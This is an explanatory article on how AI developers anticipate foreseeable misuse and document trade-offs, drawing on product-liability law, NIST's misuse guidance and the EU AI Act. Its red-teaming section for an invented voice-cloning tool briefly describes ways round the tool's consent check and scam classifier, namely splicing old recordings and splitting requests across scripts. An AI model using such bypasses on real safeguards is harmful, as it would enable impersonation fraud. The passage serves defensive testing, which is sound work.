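# How AI developers anticipate foreseeable misuse and document trade-offs between speed, accuracy, privacy and oversight

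## What foreseeable misuse and a documented trade-off are

Foreseeable misuse is use of a product outside its intended purpose, whether careless or malicious, that a person with ordinary knowledge of human behaviour would expect. The intended purpose is the use the developer designed and described the product for. The idea comes from product safety law, which holds manufacturers responsible for more than the correct use of their goods. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to chatbots, image generators, driver-assistance systems and coding tools.

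A developer that expects a misuse can add a safeguard, which is any measure that prevents, limits or detects misuse, such as a filter, an access rule or monitoring. Safeguards nearly always have drawbacks. Having a person approve every action slows the system down, and looking at conversations to find dangerous ones reduces privacy. A trade-off is a choice in which getting more of one good means accepting less of another. Developers document a trade-off by writing down the options they had, what they chose and why, in enough detail for an outsider to disagree with the choice.

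### Where the idea comes from

In *Phillips v. Ogle Aluminum Furniture* (1951), the California Court of Appeal considered whether a seller should reasonably anticipate that people will stand on a kitchen chair. A customer had stood on hers to reach a high cupboard, and she fell and was badly injured when the back came off as she climbed down. She sued the shop that had assembled the chair, allegedly with shorter screws than the factory supplied, and a jury awarded her $25,000. The shop appealed, arguing among other things that a chair is for sitting on and is no substitute for a stepladder. The court said it could not rule out, as a matter of law, that a seller should reasonably anticipate this use, so the question was one for the jury. During jury selection, most of the jurors had admitted to standing on chairs at home. In *McLaughlin v. Sears, Roebuck & Co* (1971), the New Hampshire Supreme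 Court cited the case as holding that standing on a chair is anticipated use, which goes slightly further than the California court did.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write product standards, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". This covers the behaviour of all users, including children and people with disabilities. Electropedia's *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013) preserves the wording of the 1999 edition, which is nearly the same. Under the 2014 guide, a designer identifies the likely users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, then estimates the risk from each hazard and reduces it until it is tolerable. Some risk, called residual risk, always remains. The guide's order of priority is to change the design first, then add guards, and only then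 warn the user, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions.

Foolish behaviour can be foreseeable. *The Misuse of Product Misuse* (Adler and Popper, 2019) gives the examples of people who reach under a lawn mower's housing to clear debris and carers who leave poisons where children can reach them. Adler was then a commissioner at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, and he and Popper defend its working assumption that redesigning a product is far easier than changing the behaviour of careless users. They also quote the Mississippi Supreme Court's opposing view that if customers could recover damages however they had used a product, they would have little reason beyond self-preservation to use it properly. Adler and Popper answer that most accidents come from forgetfulness, distraction or ignorance rather than deliberate risk-taking, so the threat of losing a lawsuit would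 not prevent many of them.

The duty has a limit. Under the New Mexico Supreme Court's *UJI 13-1403 NMRA* (2025), a standard jury instruction, a supplier is not liable for injuries from misuse it could not reasonably have foreseen. No one has defined exactly where that limit falls. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, an article in In Compliance Magazine, quotes one court as saying that the phrase "does not encompass the far reaches of pessimistic imagination", then lists cases that show how little this settles. Courts have found it foreseeable that teenagers would pour cologne on a lit candle to scent it, but unforeseeable that someone would hurl a beer bottle at a utility pole. They have disagreed about whether it is foreseeable that someone would rock a vending machine until it topples. A misuse that no one expected at the point of sale also becomes foreseeable as reports of it accumulate.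 This probably affects AI developers more than chair makers, since a developer that runs its model as an online service can often see the reports as they arrive.

Extending the idea of foreseeable misuse from chairs to software is now partly a matter of law. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, from KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standard-setting, explains that the Machinery Directive of 2006 required makers of machinery in the EU to consider such misuse. EU legislators used the same term in the AI Act of 2024. A separate EU directive on defective products covers software as a product, however the supplier delivers it. Its recitals explicitly mention AI providers, according to *Considerations on COM(2022)495* on the legislation-tracking site EU Monitor. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive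 2024/2853* (2024).

### Careless misuse, over-reliance and malicious use

When product safety experts considered foreseeable misuse, they mostly had careless users in mind. *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), from a working group of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, separates foreseeable misuse, which people commit in good faith, from "abuse", which they commit in bad faith or knowing that it is unlawful. Manufacturers could generally ignore abuse, except in a few areas such as security. The rule for medical devices is similar. The Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy, reports that the relevant standard counts sabotage as "abnormal use".

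In AI, foreseeable misuse now normally includes malicious use, which was once a security exception. Anyone with an account can reach a public chatbot, and one hostile person can send it thousands of requests. A developer that planned only for users acting in good faith would miss much of the harm that ordinary knowledge of human behaviour predicts.

A civil servant might paste a file of citizens' names and addresses into a public chatbot to tidy up the formatting. This is careless misuse, because the civil servant means no harm but has not thought about where the data goes. The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* of December 2025 warns that public tools such as ChatGPT can increase the risk of data leaks.

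Over-reliance means trusting a system more than its accuracy warrants. Suppose the same civil servant asks the chatbot for a rule about housing benefit, gets a plausible but made-up answer and sends it to a claimant. Language models can make up answers like this, so the UK government tells its teams to have somebody verify the output. Developers can easily overlook this kind of misuse because the person is using the tool for the job it was sold for, and the use falls outside the intended purpose only because nobody checked the answer.

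Malicious use is deliberate. Somebody generates false text and images, say, and spreads them online at scale to stir up hatred.

A safeguard against one kind of misuse may do nothing about another. A warning next to the text box might stop a hurried civil servant, but a propagandist will ignore it. A filter on hateful content may stop the propagandist, but it won't catch a wrong answer to a polite question about housing benefit.

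### Why speed, accuracy, privacy and oversight conflict

Speed means both how quickly a system responds and how quickly a developer can release it. Accuracy is how often its outputs are right. Privacy depends on how much personal information the system collects, keeps or exposes. Human oversight is a person's real ability to understand, check and stop what a system does, which requires more than having a person somewhere in the process.

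The conflict between accuracy and privacy is the best documented. In a 2019 blog post for organisations that build or buy AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wrote that, in general, the more data a machine-learning model has, the better its predictions are likely to be, and that much of the useful data is about people. The ICO's *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* gives the example of a tool that scores job applicants well but needs a lot of information about each one. The employer has to decide whether it can justify collecting that much. If it can't, it has to ask for changes or find another supplier.

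Oversight conflicts with speed because people read slowly. The UK government concedes that staff could not review every reply from a public-facing chatbot. It advises weighing the likely harm against the benefit, and not using the system where the risk is high enough. Oversight also conflicts with privacy, because a reviewer has to read a conversation to check whether it is dangerous. It can conflict with accuracy too, since the best-performing models may be ones whose workings no reviewer can follow, leaving the reviewer able to do little more than accept or reject the output.

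Speed trades off against accuracy, privacy and oversight. A second model that checks the first one's answers will catch some errors but delay every reply. Removing names from records before a test protects the people in them but takes staff time that a team in a hurry would rather use for other work.

These conflicts are common, but none is inevitable in every system. The ICO tells organisations to look first for a technique that reduces the conflict. Differential privacy, for example, mathematically limits what a dataset or model reveals about any one person. It can be used to estimate the chance that somebody could single a person out, but not how much harm that would cause. An organisation that can't measure the effects of a trade-off still has to justify its choice.

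### The cost of a threshold

Filters allow a more exact treatment. A filter is usually a classifier, a model that sorts items into classes, for example "allow" and "block". It gives each request a score for how dangerous the request looks, and the threshold is the score above which the system acts. (Human reviewers have thresholds too: the standard a case must meet before they step in.)

A filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless case that the filter flags or blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags or blocks. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful case that the filter lets through, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. No threshold removes both errors, because harmful and harmless requests often look alike. Much knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both protective and harmful ends.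 For example, a question about how a poison acts on the body may well come from a nurse. A stricter threshold therefore produces fewer misses but more false positives.

How good a bargain that is depends on the base rate, which is how common harmful cases are among all cases. The average cost per request is:

(share harmful × false negative rate × cost of a miss) + (share harmless × false positive rate × cost of a wrong block)

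The numbers in this example are invented. A service receives a million requests a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The developer judges missing a harmful request to be 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, so it gives these errors weights of 100 and 1.

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False negative rate | 5% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 300 |
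| Harmful requests blocked | 950 | 700 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 19,980 | 999 |
| False share of all blocks | 95% | 59% |

The formula gives (0.001 × 0.05 × 100) + (0.999 × 0.02 × 1) = 0.025 for the strict threshold and (0.001 × 0.30 × 100) + (0.999 × 0.001 × 1) = 0.031 for the lenient one, so the strict threshold is slightly better. The lenient one would have been better if the developer had judged a miss to be only 50 times as bad as a wrong block. The two thresholds are equally good when a miss is about 76 times as bad.

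The last row of the table shows that 95% of the strict filter's alarms are false, even though it catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks only 2% of harmless ones. This happens because there are 999 harmless requests for every harmful one, so 2% of the harmless requests is far more than all the harmful requests combined. With the same filter and a base rate of 1 in 10, only 16% of alarms would be false. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, more than 99.9% would be false, and the lenient threshold would cost about one-fifteenth as much as the strict one. If a developer reports a filter's error rates without the base rate, readers can't tell whether the filter is worth having.

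False alarms also reduce the time people have for oversight. If a person spends two minutes on each alarm, the strict threshold requires about 87 full-time reviewers a day and the lenient one about 7.

The formula's figure of 100 is a moral judgement. Adding the harm from misses to the harm from wrong blocks also hides who is harmed, since a miss usually hurts a third party and a wrong block hurts a customer. And the false negative rate is unlikely to stay constant, because malicious users rephrase their requests until one gets through. Despite these weaknesses, filling in the formula requires developers to state their assumptions, which other people can then dispute.

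### Where developers write the reasons down

Five kinds of record come up again and again.

| Record | Who writes it | When | Who can read it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model card: a short description of a model's uses, performance and limits | The model's developer | At release | Usually anyone |
| System card: a longer report on a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards | The model's developer | At or near release | Anyone |
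| Impact assessment: an analysis of how a system could affect people | The organisation responsible for the use, which may be a customer of the developer | Before the use begins, with later revisions | The organisation and sometimes a regulator; some organisations publish it |
| Technical documentation: the file on design and risks that EU law requires | The provider of the system | Before the system goes on the market, with later updates | Regulators |
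| Engineering post: an article on how a feature works and why | The engineers who built it | Around or after launch | Anyone |

The impact assessment has the fullest official instructions for recording trade-offs. UK data protection law requires one for most uses of AI on personal data. The ICO expects the organisation to describe any trade-off, such as between accuracy and collecting less data, and to give its method and reasons. The organisation must also show which less risky alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. It then records whether it has eliminated, reduced or accepted each risk. If it cannot reduce a remaining high risk, it must consult the ICO before it starts. The UK government encourages public bodies to publish these assessments, but private companies can generally leave theirs unpublished.

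At the other extreme, an engineering post has no set form, so the engineers may explain a rejected design in more detail than any official document would include, or leave it out.

### What a useful record contains

To check a trade-off, a reader needs the options, the measurements, the choice, the reason for it, the person responsible and the review date. The entry for the invented filter above might read like this:

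- Options: no filter, the lenient threshold or the strict threshold.
- Measurements: both error rates for each threshold, the test they came from, and an estimate that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. Average costs are 0.1 with no filter, 0.031 with the lenient threshold and 0.025 with the strict one.
- Choice: the strict threshold.
- Reason: the team judges a miss to be 100 times as bad as a wrong block.
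- Person responsible: the head of safety, by name.
- Review: in three months, or as soon as the harmful share falls below 1 in 1,300, where the lenient threshold becomes cheaper.

Regulators ask for much the same. The ICO wants the reasons for adopting or rejecting a technical approach, the criteria behind the final decision, clear lines of accountability with independent approval, and regular review. Its audit toolkit, *Data protection by design*, warns that a poor analysis could lead to a system that puts one criterion ahead of a more important one.

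Naming a responsible person is hard in a large company, where one team owns the product, another tests it and a committee signs it off. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers how the EU's code of practice addresses this for developers of general-purpose AI models. A developer must assign four separate responsibilities for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

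Some evidence suggests that undocumented reasons are lost quickly. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 people while testing a method for outside assessment on two real systems, one that tagged business documents and one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. Staff turnover had left gaps in what both teams knew about their own earlier decisions, and the housing tool had passed through three teams. The sample is small, and the researchers call the work exploratory. Their scoring grid is still a useful yardstick because a team can't reach the upper two of its four grades for handling risk unless it has considered who might misuse the system.

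Manufacturers have a legal reason to document fewer hazards. According to In Compliance Magazine, listing a hazard in a risk assessment could arguably count as an admission that it was foreseeable, so the magazine suggests some screening before the assessment starts. But it also warns that a plaintiff may seize on whatever the manufacturer left out, and advises including doubtful cases with a note that their probability is close to zero. On balance it favours documentation, because it considers the best defence in court to be proof that experienced people used the best available methods to anticipate misuse.

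## How teams look for misuse before release

Developers look for misuse before release in five main ways: threat modelling, written misuse cases, red teaming, trials that measure how much a model helps a novice, and searches through records of past incidents. To see how these work, suppose a small company is building a voice-cloning tool. A customer uploads 30 seconds of somebody speaking and types a script, and the tool returns a recording of that voice reading it. The intended customers are audiobook publishers and people losing their speech to illness. The company, its tests and its results are invented.

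### Threat modelling

Threat modelling means working out who might misuse a product, by what means, what harm they might cause, and how much the product adds to what they can already do. The most complete instructions for this are in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body. NIST asks developers to write a threat profile for each danger, setting out the actor, the chain of tasks the actor has to complete, how far the model helps with each task, and the resulting harm.

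For the voice tool, the obvious actor is a scammer who phones an elderly woman, pretends to be her grandson and asks for bail money.

| Task | Does the tool help? | What the scammer could do without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a target and her grandson's name | No | Search social media |
| Get a recording of the grandson | No | Download a video he posted |
| Imitate his voice | Yes, a lot | Use a rival's tool, or sob on a bad line |
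| Keep up a conversation | A little, because it only reads typed scripts | Talk in person and blame a cold |
| Collect the money | No | Send a courier |

The tool helps a lot with only one task in five. NIST says that serious harm often takes a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. Controls elsewhere in the chain can matter more than anything the developer does. For example, a bank that delays suspicious transfers might stop more of these scams than a better filter on the tool.

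The last column is for estimating marginal risk, which is the risk a product adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. NIST confines its guidance to marginal risk. This makes sense up to a point, because withholding a product that adds no risk protects nobody. But if six firms sell equally good voice clones, each can truthfully claim to add almost no risk, even though together they have made the scam cheap. NIST partly addresses this by telling developers to consider scale and cost as well as quality. A tool that lets one scammer make 500 calls a day adds risk even if each clone is no better than a rival's.

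One ability, such as voice cloning, may need several threat profiles. A daily limit on clips would hamper a scammer who needs many, but it would not stop a man who already has recordings of his former wife and needs only one clip to fake her confession. Engineers also use threat profiles to decide what to block. Some developers, for example, use filters to block help with biological weapons.

### Written misuse cases

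AI 800-1 covers only deliberate misuse, and only of large general-purpose models, so the voice company has to find careless misuse some other way. Software teams commonly write use cases, which describe step by step how somebody uses a product for its intended purpose. A misuse case does the same for a use outside it. Here are two for the voice tool:

- A podcast editor clones a guest's voice to repair a fluffed sentence. He doesn't ask her, because the change seems too small to matter, and the episode goes out with her giving a figure she never gave.
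- A pharmacy uses the tool to record dosage instructions. Nobody listens to the recordings, and in one of them "fifteen" sounds like "fifty".

A threat model would probably miss both the editor's case and the pharmacy's, because neither involves an attacker. The two cases also need different safeguards. Requiring the speaker's consent would stop the editor but not the pharmacy, which needs someone to check the recordings.

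Designers can use prompts to think of such cases. Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, made 24 cards, 14 for values a design should promote and 10 for values it should protect. Designers put conflicting values side by side while the product is still an idea. For the voice tool, they might put the card for a patient's independence next to the card for consent, because a patient who can no longer speak can't record a consent statement. Thirty designers found the first version clear and useful but didn't like leaving their usual software to use it, so the researchers rebuilt it in FigJam, a shared online whiteboard, and studied 12 designers using it. The designers said the cards helped them anticipate harms, though a count of the harms they found with and without the cards would be stronger evidence.

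A product is also easiest to drop at the ideas stage. In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked practitioners to sort AI product ideas by risk and benefit before anyone built them. The practitioners were willing to consider ethical risks alongside commercial ones, and they identified low-risk, high-benefit ideas.

### Red teaming

A red team is a group that attacks a system on its developer's behalf to find weaknesses. Suppose the voice company has added two safeguards. The speaker must read a random sentence aloud before the tool clones their voice, and a classifier blocks scripts that ask for money.

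NIST recommends giving a red team a definite goal and a measure of success. The company might give three outsiders two weeks to produce clips of a colleague asking for a bank transfer, and count how many of 20 attempts yield a usable clip. The colleague agrees to the test but does not read the consent sentence. The team might splice that sentence together from the colleague's old interviews or fake it with a rival's tool. To get past the classifier, it might split the request across several harmless-looking scripts. If 7 attempts succeed, the company knows that the safeguards are weak and roughly how they fail.

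If none of the testers succeed, the company learns much less, because real scammers have more time and there are more of them. NIST therefore advises comparing the team's skills, time and resources with those of a likely attacker, and making up any shortfall by giving the team extra access or an easier task. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and the company should waive any terms of service that would prevent the testing. Testing the model with and without its safeguards also shows how much of the protection comes from the safeguards and how much from the model itself.

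Some attacks are too dangerous or unethical to try. A company can't defraud a real retiree to see whether a scam works, for example, so it uses a stand-in, called a proxy task. NIST says the proxy must be at least as easy as the real misuse, because failing at a harder task wouldn't show that the real misuse would fail too.

### Trials that measure how much a model helps

An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. NIST includes these trials among its methods because the contributions of people and models are often hard to separate, so testing the model alone would miss part of the effect. In a biology trial, for example, novices might use a model to help make a harmless agent that resembles a dangerous one.

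The voice company could recruit 300 people with no audio experience and randomly assign them to three equal groups. The first gets the new tool with its safeguards switched off, the second gets any free cloning tool its members can find, and the third gets no cloning tool. Everybody has an hour to imitate a volunteer. The volunteers' relatives, who have agreed to take part, then listen over the phone to a mix of real and imitated voices.

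| Group | Imitations that fooled a relative |
| --- | --- |
| New tool | 62 of 100 |
| Free tools | 48 of 100 |
| No cloning tool | 5 of 100 |

Uplift is the success rate with the new tool minus the success rate without it. The uplift is 57 percentage points compared with people who have no cloning tool, and 14 points compared with people who have free ones. The 14-point figure is the marginal risk. A company that reported only one figure could make the same product look alarming or nearly harmless.

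The 14-point uplift is also uncertain. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 28 points, so the true uplift could be close to zero or large. Halving that interval would take about four times as many people. The trial probably also understates the danger, because relatives who know that some voices are fake will listen more suspiciously than a frightened grandmother would.

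Trials like this are expensive, so NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests. If a model fails a task that is clearly easier than the misuse, it probably can't help much with the misuse. If it passes, the developer has learned little and needs a more realistic test.

### Searching records of past incidents

The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC gather public reports of harm involving AI. Relevant reports are hard to find because a useful warning may come from a very different product.

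*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents the newest tool for finding possible misuse before release. The tool matched 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC with 10,443 products from the launch site Product Hunt. It describes each product and incident by eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the kind of output. It scores each pair by adding weighted points for shared features and for similarity between their descriptions, with the most weight given to a shared type of technology.

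For Selzy, an email marketing tool, the system found a case of researchers using ChatGPT to write phishing emails that could get past spam filters. A simpler search that compared only the wording of descriptions returned a case of Amazon's Alexa suggesting a dangerous physical challenge. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the new system's results better in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86%. The figure was 85% for products launched in the 20 months after the training data ended, so the ranking worked about as well on newer products. But GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance ratings used to train the system, so the system may have learned to match GPT-4o's ratings as much as real relevance. One of the study's researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which somewhat reduces this concern.

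Tang and colleagues also had 21 students and researchers plan a risk assessment, use the tool and revise their plans. The participants rated the revised plans higher on all 11 measures. The study had no control group, so revising the plans without the tool might also have improved them.

### The steps of AI 800-1

NIST sets seven objectives, each with suggested practices and examples of the records that following them would produce.

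| Objective | What the developer does | Example of a record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Identify possible misuse | Forecasts the model's abilities from similar released models, writes threat profiles, and estimates how likely and how bad each harm is | The threat profiles and the reasons for thinking they cover enough |
| 2. Plan | Matches safeguards to the expected abilities and sets aside time and resources | Steps to take if the safeguards prove inadequate |
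| 3. Protect the model from theft, if necessary | Assesses who might steal it and secures it accordingly | A summary of security measures |
| 4. Measure the risk | Tests the model's abilities and red-teams the safeguards | Methods in enough detail for others to repeat them |
| 5. Reduce the risk before release | Adds safeguards, estimates the residual risk, and changes or delays the release if it is too high | The basis for deciding that the risk was acceptable |
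| 6. Monitor and respond | Looks for misuse, handles reports, and protects and rewards outside researchers who find flaws | The process for responding to incidents |
| 7. Disclose | Publishes regular reports and shares verified cases of misuse | A public transparency report |

Work on the first objective begins before training, when plans are easiest to change. For the fifth, NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety because attackers will keep learning after testing ends. NIST doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. Each developer judges the remaining risk against its own tolerance, so a company with a high tolerance could follow every step and still release a dangerous model.

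Under the first objective, NIST briefly says that a developer should compare its earlier predictions about similar models with what happened after their release, where the information exists. This may be the most useful record, because it would show whether the developer's threat modelling works.

The guidance is voluntary and appears to still be a draft. NIST published the second version in January 2025, after more than 70 experts commented on the first. It closed the consultation on that version on 15 March 2025 and began processing the comments, according to the latest entry in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. In a March 2026 note added to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, Werner (2024) also treats the guidance as a draft, though the status he gives dates from August 2025.

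### Tools that help developers imagine harm

All these methods depend on somebody thinking of the misuse, and researchers have built several tools to help. An early one, AHA! (Buçinca and colleagues, 2023), uses language models and crowd workers to produce examples of how a planned system might harm different people. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a study of developers who doubt that responsible AI (RAI) concerns them, describes these examples as vignettes meant to make an abstract risk assessment more realistic.

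Wang and colleagues tested *Farsight* (2024), a tool that sits beside the window where a developer writes instructions for a language model. It shows possible uses and misuses, people who might be affected and related news stories. The 42 participants, who all built prototypes with AI, first listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then assessed another product using the full tool, a lighter version or a written guide, with 14 people in each group. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser without help. On average, people who had used the full tool named 2.4 more harms than at the start, and those who had used the lighter version named 3 more. The group with the written guide showed almost no change.

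Seven raters judged the extra harms to be no more likely or severe on average. But the raters barely agreed, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. The interviews may be more informative. Several participants found it hard to imagine how people would use a feature, and especially how they would misuse it. Many had never tried, including one who said, "This is not something I would think of when developing AI products."

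More recent tools produce a document for the developer to edit. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) fills in a risk report automatically, drawing on 2,672 model cards and 649 past incidents. The researchers asked 50 developers to argue for adopting a model in a hiring system, and 74% preferred the new report to a standard model card for this task. In a second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for work in the media. With the new reports, all three groups gave better reasons and chose more cautiously. But more cautious choices aren't necessarily more accurate, and people can prefer a report that leaves out important misuse.

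In *PRIVY*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 practitioners, none of them privacy experts, a product idea and asked each to identify three privacy risks and plan how to reduce them. Half used an AI-assisted version of the paper's tool, and half used a plain template with the same steps. Thirteen independent privacy experts then scored the reports from 1 to 6 without knowing which version each practitioner had used.

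| Experts' average score | With AI | Template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks are relevant | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| Risks are severe | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| Plan addresses the risks | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| Plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

The AI version did better on every measure, but in both groups the plans scored lower than the risks. The practitioners rated their plans effective for 78% of the risks, but the experts were less confident, giving the plans an average of 3.86 across both groups, between "slightly disagree" and "slightly agree". Some of the practitioners also worried that less experienced colleagues would accept the AI's suggestions without thinking. The scores can't show whether that happens, because the experts rated finished reports, which included text that some participants had copied unchanged from the AI. Wang and colleagues tested people again without the tool, which is a better check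 on whether they had learned anything.

When Lee and colleagues interviewed practitioners for an early version of the tool, one said they "don't really like assuming our user doing something pretty bad". This reluctance could cause a team to miss obvious misuse. None of these experiments followed a product after release to compare the misuse people had imagined with the misuse that occurred.

### What developers write down about risk

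In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) looked at what developers record without such help. In July 2024 they collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 64,116 of the cards, or 14%, had a section on risks or limitations. About 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, mostly because the developer had left the site's template unfilled, so just 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, described any risk. About 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates, and only 2,672 cards had a unique one.

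Risk documentation may have been getting worse. In a 2022 snapshot of 32,111 model cards, 17% had a risk section. Rao and colleagues suspect that developers who adapt an existing model often reuse its risk section.

The researchers then compared the risks on the cards with those in the MIT Risk Repository and the AI Incident Database. The repository listed 967 risks from 43 frameworks, most of them academic. The database had 869 incidents in January 2025, mostly from news reports.

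| Kind of harm | Developers' cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human control | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of the risks they mentioned, against 27% of incidents) and technical failures (37% against 24%). These concerns were well founded, since the two categories cover about half of the recorded incidents. The biggest gap was in malicious use, which made up more than 20% of incidents but only 4% of the risks developers mentioned. The low figures for over-reliance are harder to interpret, because cases such as someone acting on a wrong answer about housing benefit rarely make the news.

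### How predictable misuse is

Rao and colleagues suggest that experts neglect malicious use and misinformation because these depend on "unpredictable human behavior". Their own figures make this a poor explanation for the most common misuse. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of all incidents, or about 130 cases, which is roughly two-thirds of the malicious use. In one case, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The category is broad, but impersonating somebody to get money is an old crime, and a developer only has to foresee that kind of misuse, not which criminal will try it next. Malicious use makes up 17% of the entries in researchers' frameworks, and researchers seem to have foreseen it much better than developers did.

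One entry in the catalogue, a card for a text-to-video model, suggests a different explanation. It listed the risk "outputs realistic faces". The developer had noticed the ability but hadn't written down who might exploit it or how, which a threat profile would have required. Motives probably matter too. Besides the reluctance that Lee and colleagues heard about, a participant in the *Farsight* study said that developers had little incentive to think about harm, and In Compliance Magazine noted that manufacturers have a legal reason to list fewer hazards.

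Unpredictability better explains why developers miss misuse of general-purpose models. Someone who shares a language model on Hugging Face may have no idea what others will build with it, and NIST lists this first among the difficulties of managing misuse. Developers also miss new kinds of misuse for this reason, because there are no past incidents to search.

The comparison may exaggerate how much developers overlook, because it sets malicious use's share of the risks listed on cards (4%) against its share of reported incidents (22%). A card that lists nine technical faults and one risk of fraud scores 10% for malicious use, yet its author hasn't overlooked fraud. The share of cards that mention malicious use at all would be a fairer measure. Rao and colleagues also counted duplicates, so the 4% partly reflects what a few much-copied cards included. GPT-4o sorted the risks and incidents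 into categories. In the researchers' check, it matched the MIT repository's own labels 83% of the time, and many of its errors involved malicious use. News coverage may favour dramatic scams, which would raise the 22%. Hugging Face cards also omit whatever companies write in internal records or regulatory filings, so the study is better evidence about people who share models openly than about the largest developers.

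## The EU AI Act and what it makes developers write down

A developer who leaves the risk section of a Hugging Face model card blank faces no penalty, and NIST's guidance is voluntary. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, will make part of this paperwork compulsory. A company that sells a "high-risk" AI system in the EU will have to assess how people might misuse it, reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and keep a file explaining its design decisions and trade-offs. After a postponement in July 2026, the first of these duties start on 2 December 2027.

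High-risk systems fall into two groups. One is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The other is AI for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring. Most AI is in neither group. In its FAQ, the European Commission cites an early estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no obligations under the Act.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer. If a software firm sells a CV-screening tool to an employer, the firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

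### The legal definition of misuse

The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but could arise from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from the system's interaction with other software, including AI. The part about human behaviour is close to ISO/IEC's definition for product standards, but the part about other systems has no equivalent for simple products such as chairs. For a CV-screening tool, that second part could cover applicants who have a chatbot rewrite their CVs until the tool scores them highly.

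The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, technical file and sales material. If the provider's advertisements promise that employers can hire without reading CVs, hiring without human review is arguably part of the intended purpose, even if the manual recommends review. A provider gains little by describing the purpose very narrowly, because predictable uses outside the description count as foreseeable misuse.

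The *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), by the law firm White & Case, lists reasonably foreseeable misuse among the core concepts that the Act either leaves undefined or defines unclearly. The Act's definition is circular, since it explains foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behaviour. *Recital 65* of the Act adds that the behaviour should be "readily predictable" given the characteristics and use of the particular system. Courts use recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, to interpret the law, but recitals don't create duties of their own.

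### The risk process in Article 9

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, a provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use, and must document it. The process has four steps:

1. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
2. It estimates and evaluates the risks from the intended use and from foreseeable misuse. Risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity.
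3. It evaluates any other risks that appear in data collected after release.
4. It adopts measures to deal with the risks.

The measures have an order of priority, much like the one in ISO/IEC's guide. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it can't eliminate. Finally it gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

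A recruiter under pressure might approve the CV tool's rejections without reading them. The firm could reduce some of this risk through design, by hiding the tool's score until the recruiter has recorded an opinion. It could then add a control that pauses anyone working implausibly fast. An instruction in the manual to read carefully would come last, and could not replace the other two measures if they were feasible.

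The provider must test the system before release, against metrics and thresholds it chose in advance. This helps anyone who later reads the file, because a firm that picks its threshold after seeing the results can always pass. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. Once risk controls are in place, the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be one that "is judged to be acceptable".

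The fourth step requires measures for the risks from the first step, which covers only the intended purpose. Taken literally, this would require a provider to evaluate the risks of misuse but not to address them. This is probably a drafting slip, because a later paragraph of Article 9 on choosing measures covers all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated, and Recital 65 explicitly includes measures against foreseeable misuse. A provider facing a fine might still argue for the literal reading.

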